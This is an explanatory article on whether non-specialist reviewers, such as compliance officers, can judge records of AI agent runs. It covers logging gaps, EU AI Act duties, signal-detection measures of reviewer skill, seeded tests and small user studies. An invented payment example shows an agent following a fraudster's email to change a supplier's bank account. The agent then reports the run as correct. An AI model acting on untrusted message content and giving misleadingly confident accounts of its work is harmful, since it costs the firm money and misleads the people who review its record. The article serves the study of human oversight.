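# Can non-specialist reviewers meaningfully evaluate records of autonomous agent actions?

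## What an agent's action record contains and who reviews it

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. A person gives it a goal, such as paying the week's invoices or moving a customer's booking, and the agent searches databases, reads and sends messages, edits files or submits forms with little or no further instruction. Most agents leave an action record, which stores in sequence the request, the agent's actions, the replies it received and the text it wrote. Engineers also call this record a trace, a log or a trajectory.

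The people who have to check these records are often not engineers. An internal auditor, compliance officer or finance manager may know exactly what the firm's rules forbid but have no training in machine learning. It matters whether these non-specialist reviewers can tell a bad run from a good one, because firms and legislators have begun to rely on them to do so. No known experiment has tested compliance officers on agent records, so the evidence has to come from other people doing similar work.

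Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that an agent is valuable largely because nobody needs to watch each step. Its actions still need checking, so people rely partly on limits set beforehand and partly on a record reviewed afterwards.

### The parts of a record

A record begins with the task request, in the words of the person who made it. It also includes the system's instructions, which the firm or the vendor wrote and the agent receives at the start of every run. They describe the agent's job, the tools it may use and the rules it should follow. Without them, a reviewer cannot tell whether an odd action followed the agent's instructions or departed from them.

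The run itself comes next. It is a loop in which the model writes some reasoning, typically a few lines about what to do next, and then issues a tool call. The call contains the name of a function in another piece of software and its parameters, which are details such as the supplier, the account and the amount. The software carries out the call and returns a tool result, which may be a document, a database row, an error message or a bare confirmation. Some calls only read data, while others change state, which means they alter something such as a file, a ledger or a bank balance. For these calls, a good record holds the value before and after the change. The loop may repeat a dozen times or several hundred before the model writes a final answer to the person who set the task.

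Some action records are incomplete. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists the events that an auditor needs: tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals, and handovers of work from one agent to another. It also distinguishes between recording that an action happened and keeping enough detail to reconstruct it. Its example is a log that shows a database query but not the query's parameters or the data that came back, so the auditor learns only that the agent looked something up.

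### An invented example

The record below is invented and tidier than most real records. A manufacturer has connected an agent to its mailbox, its bank and the accounts-payable software it uses to pay suppliers. A clerk types a request to pay the invoices due by Friday. The agent's system instructions are to pay only invoices that match a purchase order and a delivery note, and to keep supplier records up to date.

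| Step | What the system logged | The agent's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched the ledger for invoices due by Friday. Result: Dale Office Supplies, 1,150 dollars; Northgate Packaging, 48,000 dollars | "Finding the invoices to pay." |
| 2 | Opened the Dale invoice | "Reading the first invoice." |
| 3 | Compared it with the purchase order and delivery note. Result: match | "The invoice is valid." |
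| 4 | Paid Dale 1,150 dollars. Result: bank accepted | "First payment complete." |
| 5 | Opened the Northgate invoice | "Reading the second invoice." |
| 6 | Compared it with the purchase order. Result: match | "The amount is right." |
| 7 | Compared it with the delivery note. Result: match | "The goods arrived in full." |
| 8 | Searched the mailbox for "Northgate". Result: one email, two days old, with a new bank account number | "Checking for recent messages from the supplier." |
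| 9 | Changed Northgate's bank account from one ending 2207 to one ending 8841. Reason field: "confirmed by supplier". Result: success | "Northgate has moved banks. Updating its record so that the payment arrives." |
| 10 | Read the supplier record. Result: account ends 8841 | "The record is correct." |
| 11 | Prepared a payment of 48,000 dollars. Result: format check passed | "The details pass validation." |
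| 12 | Paid 48,000 dollars to the account ending 8841. Result: bank accepted | "Second payment complete." |
| 13 | Marked both invoices as paid | "Closing the invoices." |
| 14 | Sent the final answer and ended the run | "I matched and paid both invoices due this week. Supplier records are up to date." |

A fraudster wrote the email. Northgate never changed banks and the money is gone, but the record shows neither fact. Every call succeeded, and the final answer would read the same after a faultless run. This is a silent defect, an error that no failed check or error message reveals.

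The fault is in step 9, where the account number was changed. After that change, step 12 did what the clerk asked for. Step 9 would have been a fault even if the email had been genuine, because finance departments commonly treat an emailed change of bank details as suspect until someone has phoned the supplier on a number already on file. Many also want a second employee to approve the change. The record contains no sign of either precaution.

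The middle column deserves more trust than the last because it comes from the software that carried out the calls. The last column is the agent's account, meaning the reasoning, step descriptions and final summary that the agent wrote itself. The bank's confirmation at step 12 is good evidence that 48,000 dollars left the firm, but the sentence "The record is correct" at step 10 is evidence only that the model produced it. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also generate the explanation and validation that people use to justify the action, in which case the reviewer has only one source, though there seem to be several.

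In practice, the columns are less distinct than a table suggests. The model wrote "Confirmed by supplier" at step 9, and the accounting software stored it without checking it. Because the phrase appears among the logged parameters, it looks like something the software established. Tool results need similar care. Step 8 is sound evidence that an email arrived, but not that Northgate sent it.

Software writes the logged column, but that alone does not make it trustworthy, because someone may have altered the log later. Nian and colleagues grade how well a record is protected. The lowest grade is no protection, followed by a log that accepts only additions, then entries linked in a cryptographic chain, so that changing one breaks the links after it, and finally digital signatures that an outsider can verify. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic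 protection. Speed does not seem to be the obstacle, since in their own tests, checking each action before execution and writing a tamper-evident entry added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

### What a reviewer has to know

A reviewer of such a record can draw on knowledge of machine learning, the software the agent operates, and the rules or the business. Job titles don't reliably show which of these a reviewer has. An accounts-payable supervisor, for example, may know the payment software better than the engineer who built the agent.

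A reviewer needs knowledge of the business to notice the problem at step 9. They have to know that a supplier's bank details are what a fraudster most wants to change, that an email does not authorize changing them, and that a large payment three steps later makes the matter urgent. The action record contains none of this, and the system's instruction to keep supplier records up to date makes the change look appropriate. An engineer with no experience of paying suppliers could read all 14 steps and conclude that the agent had competently found stale data, corrected it and read the supplier record back to make sure. That check only confirmed that the supplier record contained what the agent had just entered.

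The reviewer may also need some knowledge of the software, depending on how the record is presented. In raw form, step 9 might be a call named `update_vendor` with a supplier number, a field named `remit_acct` and a string of digits, followed by the status code 200. A manager who does not know that `remit_acct` holds the account that receives payments will overlook the line, however well she knows the rule. She needs either to learn the field names or to have a display that translates them.

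Machine learning is the only kind of knowledge that step 9 does not require, but it becomes useful once someone has noticed the step. A specialist can explain that language models tend to mistake text in an email for an instruction, judge whether the same thing would happen again, and recognize how little the reasoning text can be relied on.

Other faults would need different reviewers. If step 7 had queried a test copy of the delivery database, the finance manager would have seen the same match, and only someone who knew the firm's systems would have recognised the address as the wrong database's. "Non-specialist" means lacking expertise in machine learning, so we can infer little from it about whether a reviewer can spot a given error. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, an executive at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United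 States, lists as a risk that general-purpose agents may lack the domain knowledge for complex, industry-specific tasks. This gives some reason for optimism about compliance officers, who are better placed than most to notice the resulting errors.

Reviewers with different jobs need different things from the same run, so one record rarely serves them all without being adapted for each. According to Shi and DiFranzo, developers need the full sequence with its exceptions, while users need to know which consequential actions were taken and what they can still change. Auditors need the origin of each piece of evidence, the permissions in force, the policy version that applied and the decisions people made.

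### Why a complete record can leave authority open

The auditor's list includes items missing from the example, and a longer log of the same kind would not supply them. Suppose the manufacturer requires a named second employee to approve any change of bank details. A reviewer cannot tell from the record whether the run broke this rule. The record contains no approval, but either nobody approved the change or the clerk's manager agreed to it in a chat message that the logging software never captured.

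Nian and colleagues formalize this point for policies that a machine can check, such as a rule that a certain tool requires prior approval from the user. Each policy depends on a set of fields, which for this rule might be the type of action, the time, and the identity of the approver. Checking a record against a policy can give three results: the run complied, the run violated the policy, or the record cannot settle the question. If even one required field is missing from every step that could bear on the policy, the result is undecidable, regardless of how many events the log holds. They concede that this is not a deep result, but it is useful because it shows that whoever designed the log determined what a reviewer can establish, probably months before the reviewer saw it. Explicit markers for the start and end of an approval stage might distinguish an approval that never happened from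 one that went unrecorded, though they regard that as an open problem.

Authority is also different from technical permission. The accounting software accepted step 9 because the agent's login had the right to edit supplier records. Somebody granted that right at some point, but that doesn't establish whether a request to pay invoices was meant to cover changing where the money goes. The login may belong to a service account that no particular person is responsible for. The trail gets longer when several agents are involved. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which one agent passes a task to another, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service. The log shows the last call but not who started the task. Shi and DiFranzo note that a trace can hold every tool call without the version of the policy that allowed it. If the firm has tightened its policy since, a reviewer may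 judge the run by a rule that did not exist at the time.

It is hard to say how common such gaps are. Shi and DiFranzo looked for clear descriptions of various controls in 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They found clear descriptions of how the agent uses tools in 40 documents and of monitoring traces in 37. The points at which a person or a policy could stop the agent were clear in 6, the independence of whatever checks the work in 4, recovery from a wrong action in 2, and a way for affected people to challenge an action in 1. These figures suggest that builders have paid more attention to tool use and monitoring than to the other controls. However, the sample is not representative, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, and a firm may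 have controls that it does not publish.

### The duties to log and to oversee

The most detailed legal duties come from the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. *Article 12* requires that these systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and these include the identities of the people who verified the results. A log for any other high-risk system can omit who approved what and still satisfy the article's explicit wording.

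*Article 14*, in the Commission's text, requires providers, the companies that supply a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces. Much of this suits a person who watches a run in progress, but a reviewer who opens the accounts-payable record the next morning cannot stop a run that has already finished.

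*Article 26*, again in the Commission's text, sets out the duties of the firm that uses the system. The firm must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions already subject to EU rules on internal governance meet the monitoring duty by complying with those rules. The article does not define competence or require a background in machine learning. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer is. Whether mandated oversight works at all is also in dispute.

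None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. The amending regulation also softened a separate duty on AI literacy, so firms must now take measures to support the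 development of their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices does not clearly fall into any of them, so the manufacturer in the example would probably have none of these duties. If it reviewed its agent's records, it would probably do so for its own reasons.

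Financial supervisors cover more of ordinary business, though so far mostly through guidance. FINRA treated agents as a new topic in its oversight report for 2026. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists among the risks that complex chains of agent actions may be difficult to reconstruct. Ruppert adds that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes, but says that his observations create no new rules and that the existing ones apply whatever technology a firm uses. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has similarly reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when an agent does the work.

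A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) lists practices that FINRA's report for 2027 suggests for agents, including detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, making payments or modifying accounts. The agent in the example could both edit a payee's account and pay into it. Under that access restriction, a person would have had to make the change at step 9 and send the money at step 12.

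## How to measure whether a review is meaningful

Suppose the manufacturer asks its accounts-payable manager to review the agent's records every week. Whether her review is meaningful depends on what the firm wants from it. The firm may want her to detect bad runs so that someone can correct them, to give sound reasons for each verdict that an auditor or an unpaid supplier could examine, or only to be the named person who answers for the outcome.

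A review can provide one of these without the others. A clerk who flags the Northgate run because something feels off has detected the fraud, but she can't tell an investigator where to look. If the fraudster had also planted a convincing note of a phone call to the supplier, a careful auditor could check the note against the firm's rule and approve the run for good reasons, and the firm would still lose the money. A finance director who signs off the week's runs without opening a record neither detects nor explains anything, though he may lose his job over the payment.

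AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, lists other roles for a human overseer, including slowing a system down in useful ways, preserving jobs, and signalling by mere presence that somebody has done some regulatory work. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, sets a stricter standard. EDPS (2025) distinguishes substantive oversight from a symbolic gesture, and calls human involvement "effective" only if it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

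A job description can establish who is answerable. To assess a reviewer's reasons, someone has to read them and check that they cite the steps that matter. To measure how well reviewers detect bad runs, a tester needs runs already known to be good or bad, and a scoring method that lucky guesses and reviewers' habits cannot distort.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory describes how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart when the evidence is noisy, as when a listener has to say whether a faint tone was present. O'Brien and Feldman point out in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks* that it also suits decisions that have little to do with the senses. A reviewer of agent records has to tell bad runs from acceptable ones. Her hit rate is the share of bad runs she flags, and her false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable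 runs she flags.

The theory assumes that every record leaves her with some degree of suspicion. Bad runs arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, because a fraud can look like routine bookkeeping and a legitimate payment can look odd. She flags whatever exceeds her threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

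d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

A reviewer's sensitivity, written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where the hit rate is the share of bad runs she flags and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable runs she flags. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who flags 84% of bad runs and 16% of acceptable ones therefore has a d′ of about 2. A reviewer who flags both groups at the same rate has a d′ of 0, even if her hit rate is high.

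A reviewer's response bias is where she sets her threshold for flagging. A common measure is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is positive for someone reluctant to flag and negative for someone quick to flag. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why bias and sensitivity should be measured separately, using the example of two people who take a memory test in which half the faces are ones they have seen before. One recognizes 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The other's rates are 98% and 50%. The first gets 84% of the answers right and the second only 74%, but both have a d′ of 2.0, which means they remember the faces equally well. The second person scores lower because of a greater readiness to say yes.

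A firm that confused a reviewer's threshold with her sensitivity would choose the wrong remedy. Instructions and incentives can move her threshold, but to raise her sensitivity, the firm has to give her better evidence or teach her to make better use of the evidence she has.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity and response bias. They count unfair outputs as errors, as well as inaccurate ones. Unfairness is harder to score because the tester must first choose a standard of fairness. Agent records raise the same difficulty. Changing Northgate's bank details without phoning the supplier is clearly a fault in a firm that requires the call. In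 a firm without that rule, two managers might disagree about whether it is a fault, and the tester then can't say whether flagging it is a hit or a false alarm.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also treat monitoring as signal detection and name three preconditions for sensitivity: the relevant cues must be available, the overseer must notice them, and she must interpret them correctly. A review of the invented invoice record could fail at each point. If the logging software never captured the manager's approval, that cue is unavailable. If the change of account appears as a string of digits after `remit_acct`, the reviewer may not notice it. If she doesn't know that fraudsters send emails about new bank details, she won't suspect fraud even when she notices the change. Training about fraud would help only with the last failure.

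### When bad runs are rare

In an invented example, an agent at a large firm completes 10,000 runs a week, of which 20 are bad, and reviewers read them all. The reviewers have a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which gives a d′ of about 1.9, close to that of the two people in the memory test. They catch 12 of the 20 bad runs and also flag 499 of the 9,980 acceptable ones. Of their 511 flags, 12 are right, or about 2.3%.

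A stricter or looser threshold doesn't solve the problem. The table keeps d′ at 1.9 and moves only the threshold.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Bad runs caught | Acceptable runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25% | 0.5% | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| As above | 60% | 5% | 12 | 499 | 2.3% |
| Loose | 90% | 27% | 18 | about 2,680 | 0.7% |

This happens because prevalence, the share of runs that are bad, is low. With prevalence p, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, the share of flags that are right is pH / (pH + (1 − p)F). When p is 0.2%, acceptable runs outnumber bad ones by 499 to 1, so even a small F produces far more false flags than true ones. At a hit rate of 60%, the reviewers could raise at most 12 false alarms a week, a rate of about 0.12%, for half their flags to be right.

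Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that detects intruders in computer networks. His paper was on the base-rate fallacy, the habit of judging a test by its accuracy and forgetting how rare its target is. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calculates what it means for staffing. He takes a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets of data an hour, and a detector that raises a false alarm on 0.37% of them. An analyst can examine 12 alerts an hour, so the false alarms alone would occupy about 37,000 analysts on every shift. He intends this figure only as an order of magnitude, and few detectors send every suspect packet to a person. But the prevalence in the invented example isn't unrealistically low for security work. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening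 and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large security operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for agents that pay invoices.

The same arithmetic makes experimental results easy to misread. Erbacher mentions an intrusion-detection test set in which 40% of the items were attacks. If the reviewers in the example took a test with that share of bad runs, about 89% of their flags would be right, with no change in their skill. Hit rates and false-alarm rates carry over from a test to the workplace better than the share of correct flags does, but even they may not carry over fully, since people tend to miss more of what they seldom see.

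It also helps to check how a published "false-alarm rate" is defined, because Erbacher found several incompatible definitions in the intrusion-detection literature. Some researchers divide the false alarms by all the harmless items, as here, and others divide by all the alarms. The reviewers in the example have a false-alarm rate of 5% under the first definition and 97.7% under the second.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

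Firms can easily count how often reviewers approve an agent's actions. But a high approval rate can't establish that the agent is reliable or that the reviewers are inattentive, because either could produce it.

The reviewers in the example approve 94.9% of runs. Someone who flagged 511 runs at random would have the same approval rate but catch, on average, one bad run instead of 12. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of runs, which is only 20 fewer per 10,000 than a reviewer who approved everything without reading.

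A low approval rate is no better as evidence, because a nervous reviewer can reject hundreds of good runs and still miss the bad ones. Percent correct, or accuracy, also fails as a measure. The reviewers who catch 12 bad runs judge 94.9% of all runs correctly, while the one who approves everything judges 99.8% correctly. Erbacher considers accuracy irrelevant in security work because ignoring a harmless packet counts as much as catching an attack.

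### Reading fewer runs

Reading 10,000 records a week takes 833 hours at five minutes each, the pace that Erbacher assumes for security analysts. That is full-time work for about 21 reviewers, not counting the time needed to investigate the 511 flags. A firm that bought an agent to save labour is unlikely to hire that many people, so it will read fewer records, which it can select at random or with software.

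The next table compares a full review, a 5% random sample, and an automatic filter that sends reviewers 90% of the bad runs and 2% of the acceptable ones. The reviewers' hit rate stays at 60% and their false-alarm rate at 5% in all three cases.

| | Runs read | Hours | Bad runs caught | Acceptable runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 10,000 | 833 | 12 | 499 | 2.3% |
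| 5% random sample | 500 | 42 | 0.6 | 25 | 2.3% |
| Filter, then review | 218 | 18 | 10.8 | 10 | 52% |

The sample contains an average of one bad run a week, and the reviewers catch 60% of the bad runs they see, so in just over half of all weeks they catch nothing. This makes the sample close to useless for stopping bad runs. But because the runs are chosen at random, it gives an unbiased, though imprecise, view of what the agent usually does. If the reviewers found no bad run among the 500, the firm could be 95% confident only that there were fewer than about 100 bad runs that week.

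The filter does far better, for reasons that have little to do with the reviewers. Its d′ is about 3.3, so it is much better than they are at telling bad runs from acceptable ones. It also raises the prevalence of bad runs in their queue from 0.2% to about 8%. The reviewers then cut false flags from about 200 to 10, but they also approve 7 of the 18 bad runs that the filter had caught. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false flag and a missed fraud each do.

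The figures in the last row also assume independence, meaning that a bad run that passes the filter is no easier or harder for the reviewers to judge than other bad runs, and that the same holds for acceptable runs. This is unlikely to be quite true, since the filter and the reviewers probably react to some of the same signs. The filter drops only two bad runs, so if the reviewers judge each record as they would have in a full review, they still catch between 10 and 12. The number of false flags is much less certain, because the acceptable runs that reach the reviewers are those the software marked as suspicious, and they may look suspicious to a person as well. If the reviewers flagged 20% of them instead of 5%, there would be about 40 false flags, and the share of correct flags would fall from 52% to 21%.

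A firm that relies on a filter also needs to know what the filter misses, and sampling reveals this slowly. The 9,782 runs that the filter holds back include two bad ones. Reviewers who read 500 of the held-back runs every week would come across a bad one about every ten weeks and recognize one about every 16 weeks.

### Seeded tests

The calculations above assumed a hit rate of 60%, but a real firm doesn't know its reviewer's hit rate. When she approves a bad run, the firm files it with the acceptable ones and may never find out, so it can't tell from its own records how many she missed.

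A seeded test avoids this problem by placing known bad items among the real ones. At airports, X-ray software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag, and the screener either reports it or lets the bag go. The software then displays a message that the threat was artificial, and the result goes into the screener's file. The airport can use these results to measure how often its screeners detect weapons, without relying on real cases.

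For agent records, a tester could copy the record of a legitimate payment, insert a change of bank account before the money is sent, and adjust the later steps to match. If the tester adds 50 such records over several weeks and the reviewers flag 30, the estimated hit rate is 60%, but with so few records the true rate could be between about 46% and 72%. The tester could also run the altered records through the automatic filter to measure how many it misses.

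Seeded items alone aren't enough, because a reviewer who flags everything would find all 50. Testing only one kind of item and reporting the score as accuracy is still a surprisingly common mistake, according to the encyclopedia's article. Because bad runs are rare, nearly all the ordinary runs are acceptable, so the share that reviewers flag (5.1% in the example) is a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. The firm can then calculate d′ from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. If a reviewer catches every seeded item, z has no finite value. With the small correction recommended in the encyclopedia, someone who caught 25 out of 25 gets a hit rate of 98% rather than 100%.

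Testers can only plant faults they have thought of, so reviewers who score well may still miss a new kind of fraud. Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted faults by traces left when the records were edited. Planting faults also changes the performance being measured, because it makes bad runs more common and may keep reviewers more alert.

Regulators could demand tests of this kind. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare them with a cheaper alternative, a checklist drawn from Article 14 of the AI Act. An auditor using a checklist would confirm, for example, that there is a stop button and that the overseer has had training and knows about automation bias. In an empirical test, the auditor would watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect erroneous outputs and override them correctly. Such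 tests are expensive and require experimental expertise, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them or how far a result in one setting applies to another. The researchers suggest combining the methods, using an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt. The manager who approves everything unread could pass the checklist, but 50 seeded records would reveal within a few weeks that she isn't reading them.

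### Conditions for effective oversight

Detecting a problem is of little use if nobody can act on it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and set four conditions that an overseer must meet. She needs causal power, which is the ability to change the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would avert it. She also needs the self-control to decide on an action and carry it out, and her intentions must fit the role.

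Someone who reads the invoice record after the run still has some causal power. She can ask the bank to recall the money, restore the old account number and suspend the agent before its next run, so her review may prevent a second loss. If her flags go to a mailbox that nobody reads, she has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a choice that makes no real difference. Exhaustion can undermine her self-control, and so can a job dull enough to make an ordinary person's mind wander. Intentions can be a problem even when the reviewer is honest. A manager whose bonus depends on paying suppliers on time has a reason not to hold up a payment.

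Sterz and colleagues list working conditions that help or hinder oversight. Expertise in the task helps, and so does preselecting which outputs to review, as the filter did. Accountability can work either way. An overseer who has to justify her decisions may pay closer attention. But if she must report every override and fears she could not defend one, she may let through an output she believes is wrong. In signal detection terms, the reporting rule raises her threshold for overriding the system without improving her sensitivity to errors.

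These conditions apply to a person in a particular job, and no one person has to meet them for every risk. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers: people who correct single outputs as they appear, developers who watch for patterns and change the system, and compliance officers who enforce regulations and contracts. In their example, a hospital's compliance officer orders a model to be retrained because of patient reports. She does not need to be good at spotting a wrong diagnosis in a single scan. Similarly, a compliance officer at the manufacturer might contribute more by noticing that the agent can both edit a supplier's details and pay that supplier than by reading payment records one at a time.

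### The dispute over oversight mandates

If detection is as hard as the arithmetic suggests, laws that require human oversight may do harm, as Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a study of 41 policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, yet the policies make a faulty algorithm look safe to adopt because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an "illusion of control" and of individual overseers becoming scapegoats for designers and organizations.

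Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. A private firm's accounts department has no obvious equivalent of public approval, but the firm could still require evidence. It could run a seeded test before giving the agent access to the bank account, and withhold access if the reviewers did badly.

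Sterz and colleagues find the evidence more mixed than Green does. They cite cases in which operators detected errors by automated systems, and research on training and design that might help more operators do so. They also acknowledge the irony, noted by critics, that organizations often adopt AI because it outperforms people and then appoint those same people to check it.

Another reply to Green is that somebody must stay accountable even if detection is weak, because otherwise no one with the power to change the system would have a strong reason to do so. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports a similar view among officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among countries. They consider overall accountability more important than having a person in the loop. This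 reply is more a different way of assigning responsibility than a defence of oversight mandates, and Green could accept much of it.

The real disagreement is about who should be accountable. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control, though they caution against reading this as a legal test. A reviewer who had five minutes and a record with no sign of the fraud lacked epistemic access, so blaming her would be unjust as well as useless. The executive who let the agent change bank details and set the five-minute limit could not have known about the Northgate email either. But he could have found out that his reviewers miss 8 bad runs in 20, and he had the power to restrict the agent.

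Senior managers at British financial firms already answer for what an AI agent does, but the lawyer David Rundle thinks AI exposes a gap in their accountability. In *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), he complains that the Financial Conduct Authority's recent findings on good practice in the use of AI do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

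## Experiments on reviewing a finished agent run

The reviewers in the invented firm caught 60% of the bad runs and wrongly flagged 5% of the acceptable ones. Researchers have only recently begun to measure such rates with real people and real agents, and their experiments are small. Most participants were technology workers, programmers or regular users of AI tools, but their task was much like a compliance officer's. They had to decide whether an agent's finished work was right when the result looked complete.

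### Web searches judged by technology workers

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before. Magentic-UI's ordinary record contains the plan, a short description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

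In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in while it worked, so the results reflect supervision as well as review. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

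The participant whose pizza order failed had added garlic puffs and fries to it. The record listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right figure. Another saw that the agent was not on the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

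The next study examined only review. Participants, eight of whom had taken part before, imagined that they had given the agent a task earlier and come back to find it done. They saw the agent's answer, the full record, and a summary that the researchers had made by hand. They were asked whether the answer was correct, and could reply that they had too little information to tell.

The researchers compared three kinds of summary. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second justified the answer in a few sentences, with phrases linked to screenshots as citations. The third listed requirements and assumptions. Requirements are conditions the answer must meet, and someone could write them down before the run. For example, if the task is to find the price of a train ticket for Friday, the agent must have searched Friday's trains. Assumptions are choices the agent made that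 affect the answer and are hard to foresee, such as pricing a museum membership for a family on the basis that they won't bring guests.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

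Participants given the list of requirements and assumptions did best on wrong answers and no worse on right ones, so the list seems to have done more than make them suspicious. But each summary came with its own tasks, and the list's tasks may have been easier. There were also too few verdicts to establish the ranking. If the verdicts are treated as independent, the true rate could be from 22% to 59% for the flowchart and from 45% to 81% for the list. On some tasks the researchers counted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict, which they decided after the study had begun but before they analysed the results. Participants with the list also took longest and went back to the full record most often, so some of the improvement may have come from extra work.

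The final study was a fairer comparison. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the ordinary record and four with a new interface that included the requirements and assumptions. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown, and a red cross as contradicted. Clicking a symbol took the participant to the relevant action and screenshot. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each run and could use the web freely.

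Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77% with the new interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the difference as 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface could have done moderate harm or a great deal of good. Although the new interface was meant to expose errors, counts worked out from the published averages show that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. With so few wrong answers, the true rate for each display could lie between about 35% and 72%. The whole gain came from the right answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the ordinary record and none with the new interface.

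The new interface made participants more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record. That effect is 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88, and is based on 11 wrongly accepted answers for each display. With the new interface, participants were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they correctly rejected one (4.2). They spent less time on the errors they found, 230 seconds instead of 271, but the interval for that effect includes zero.

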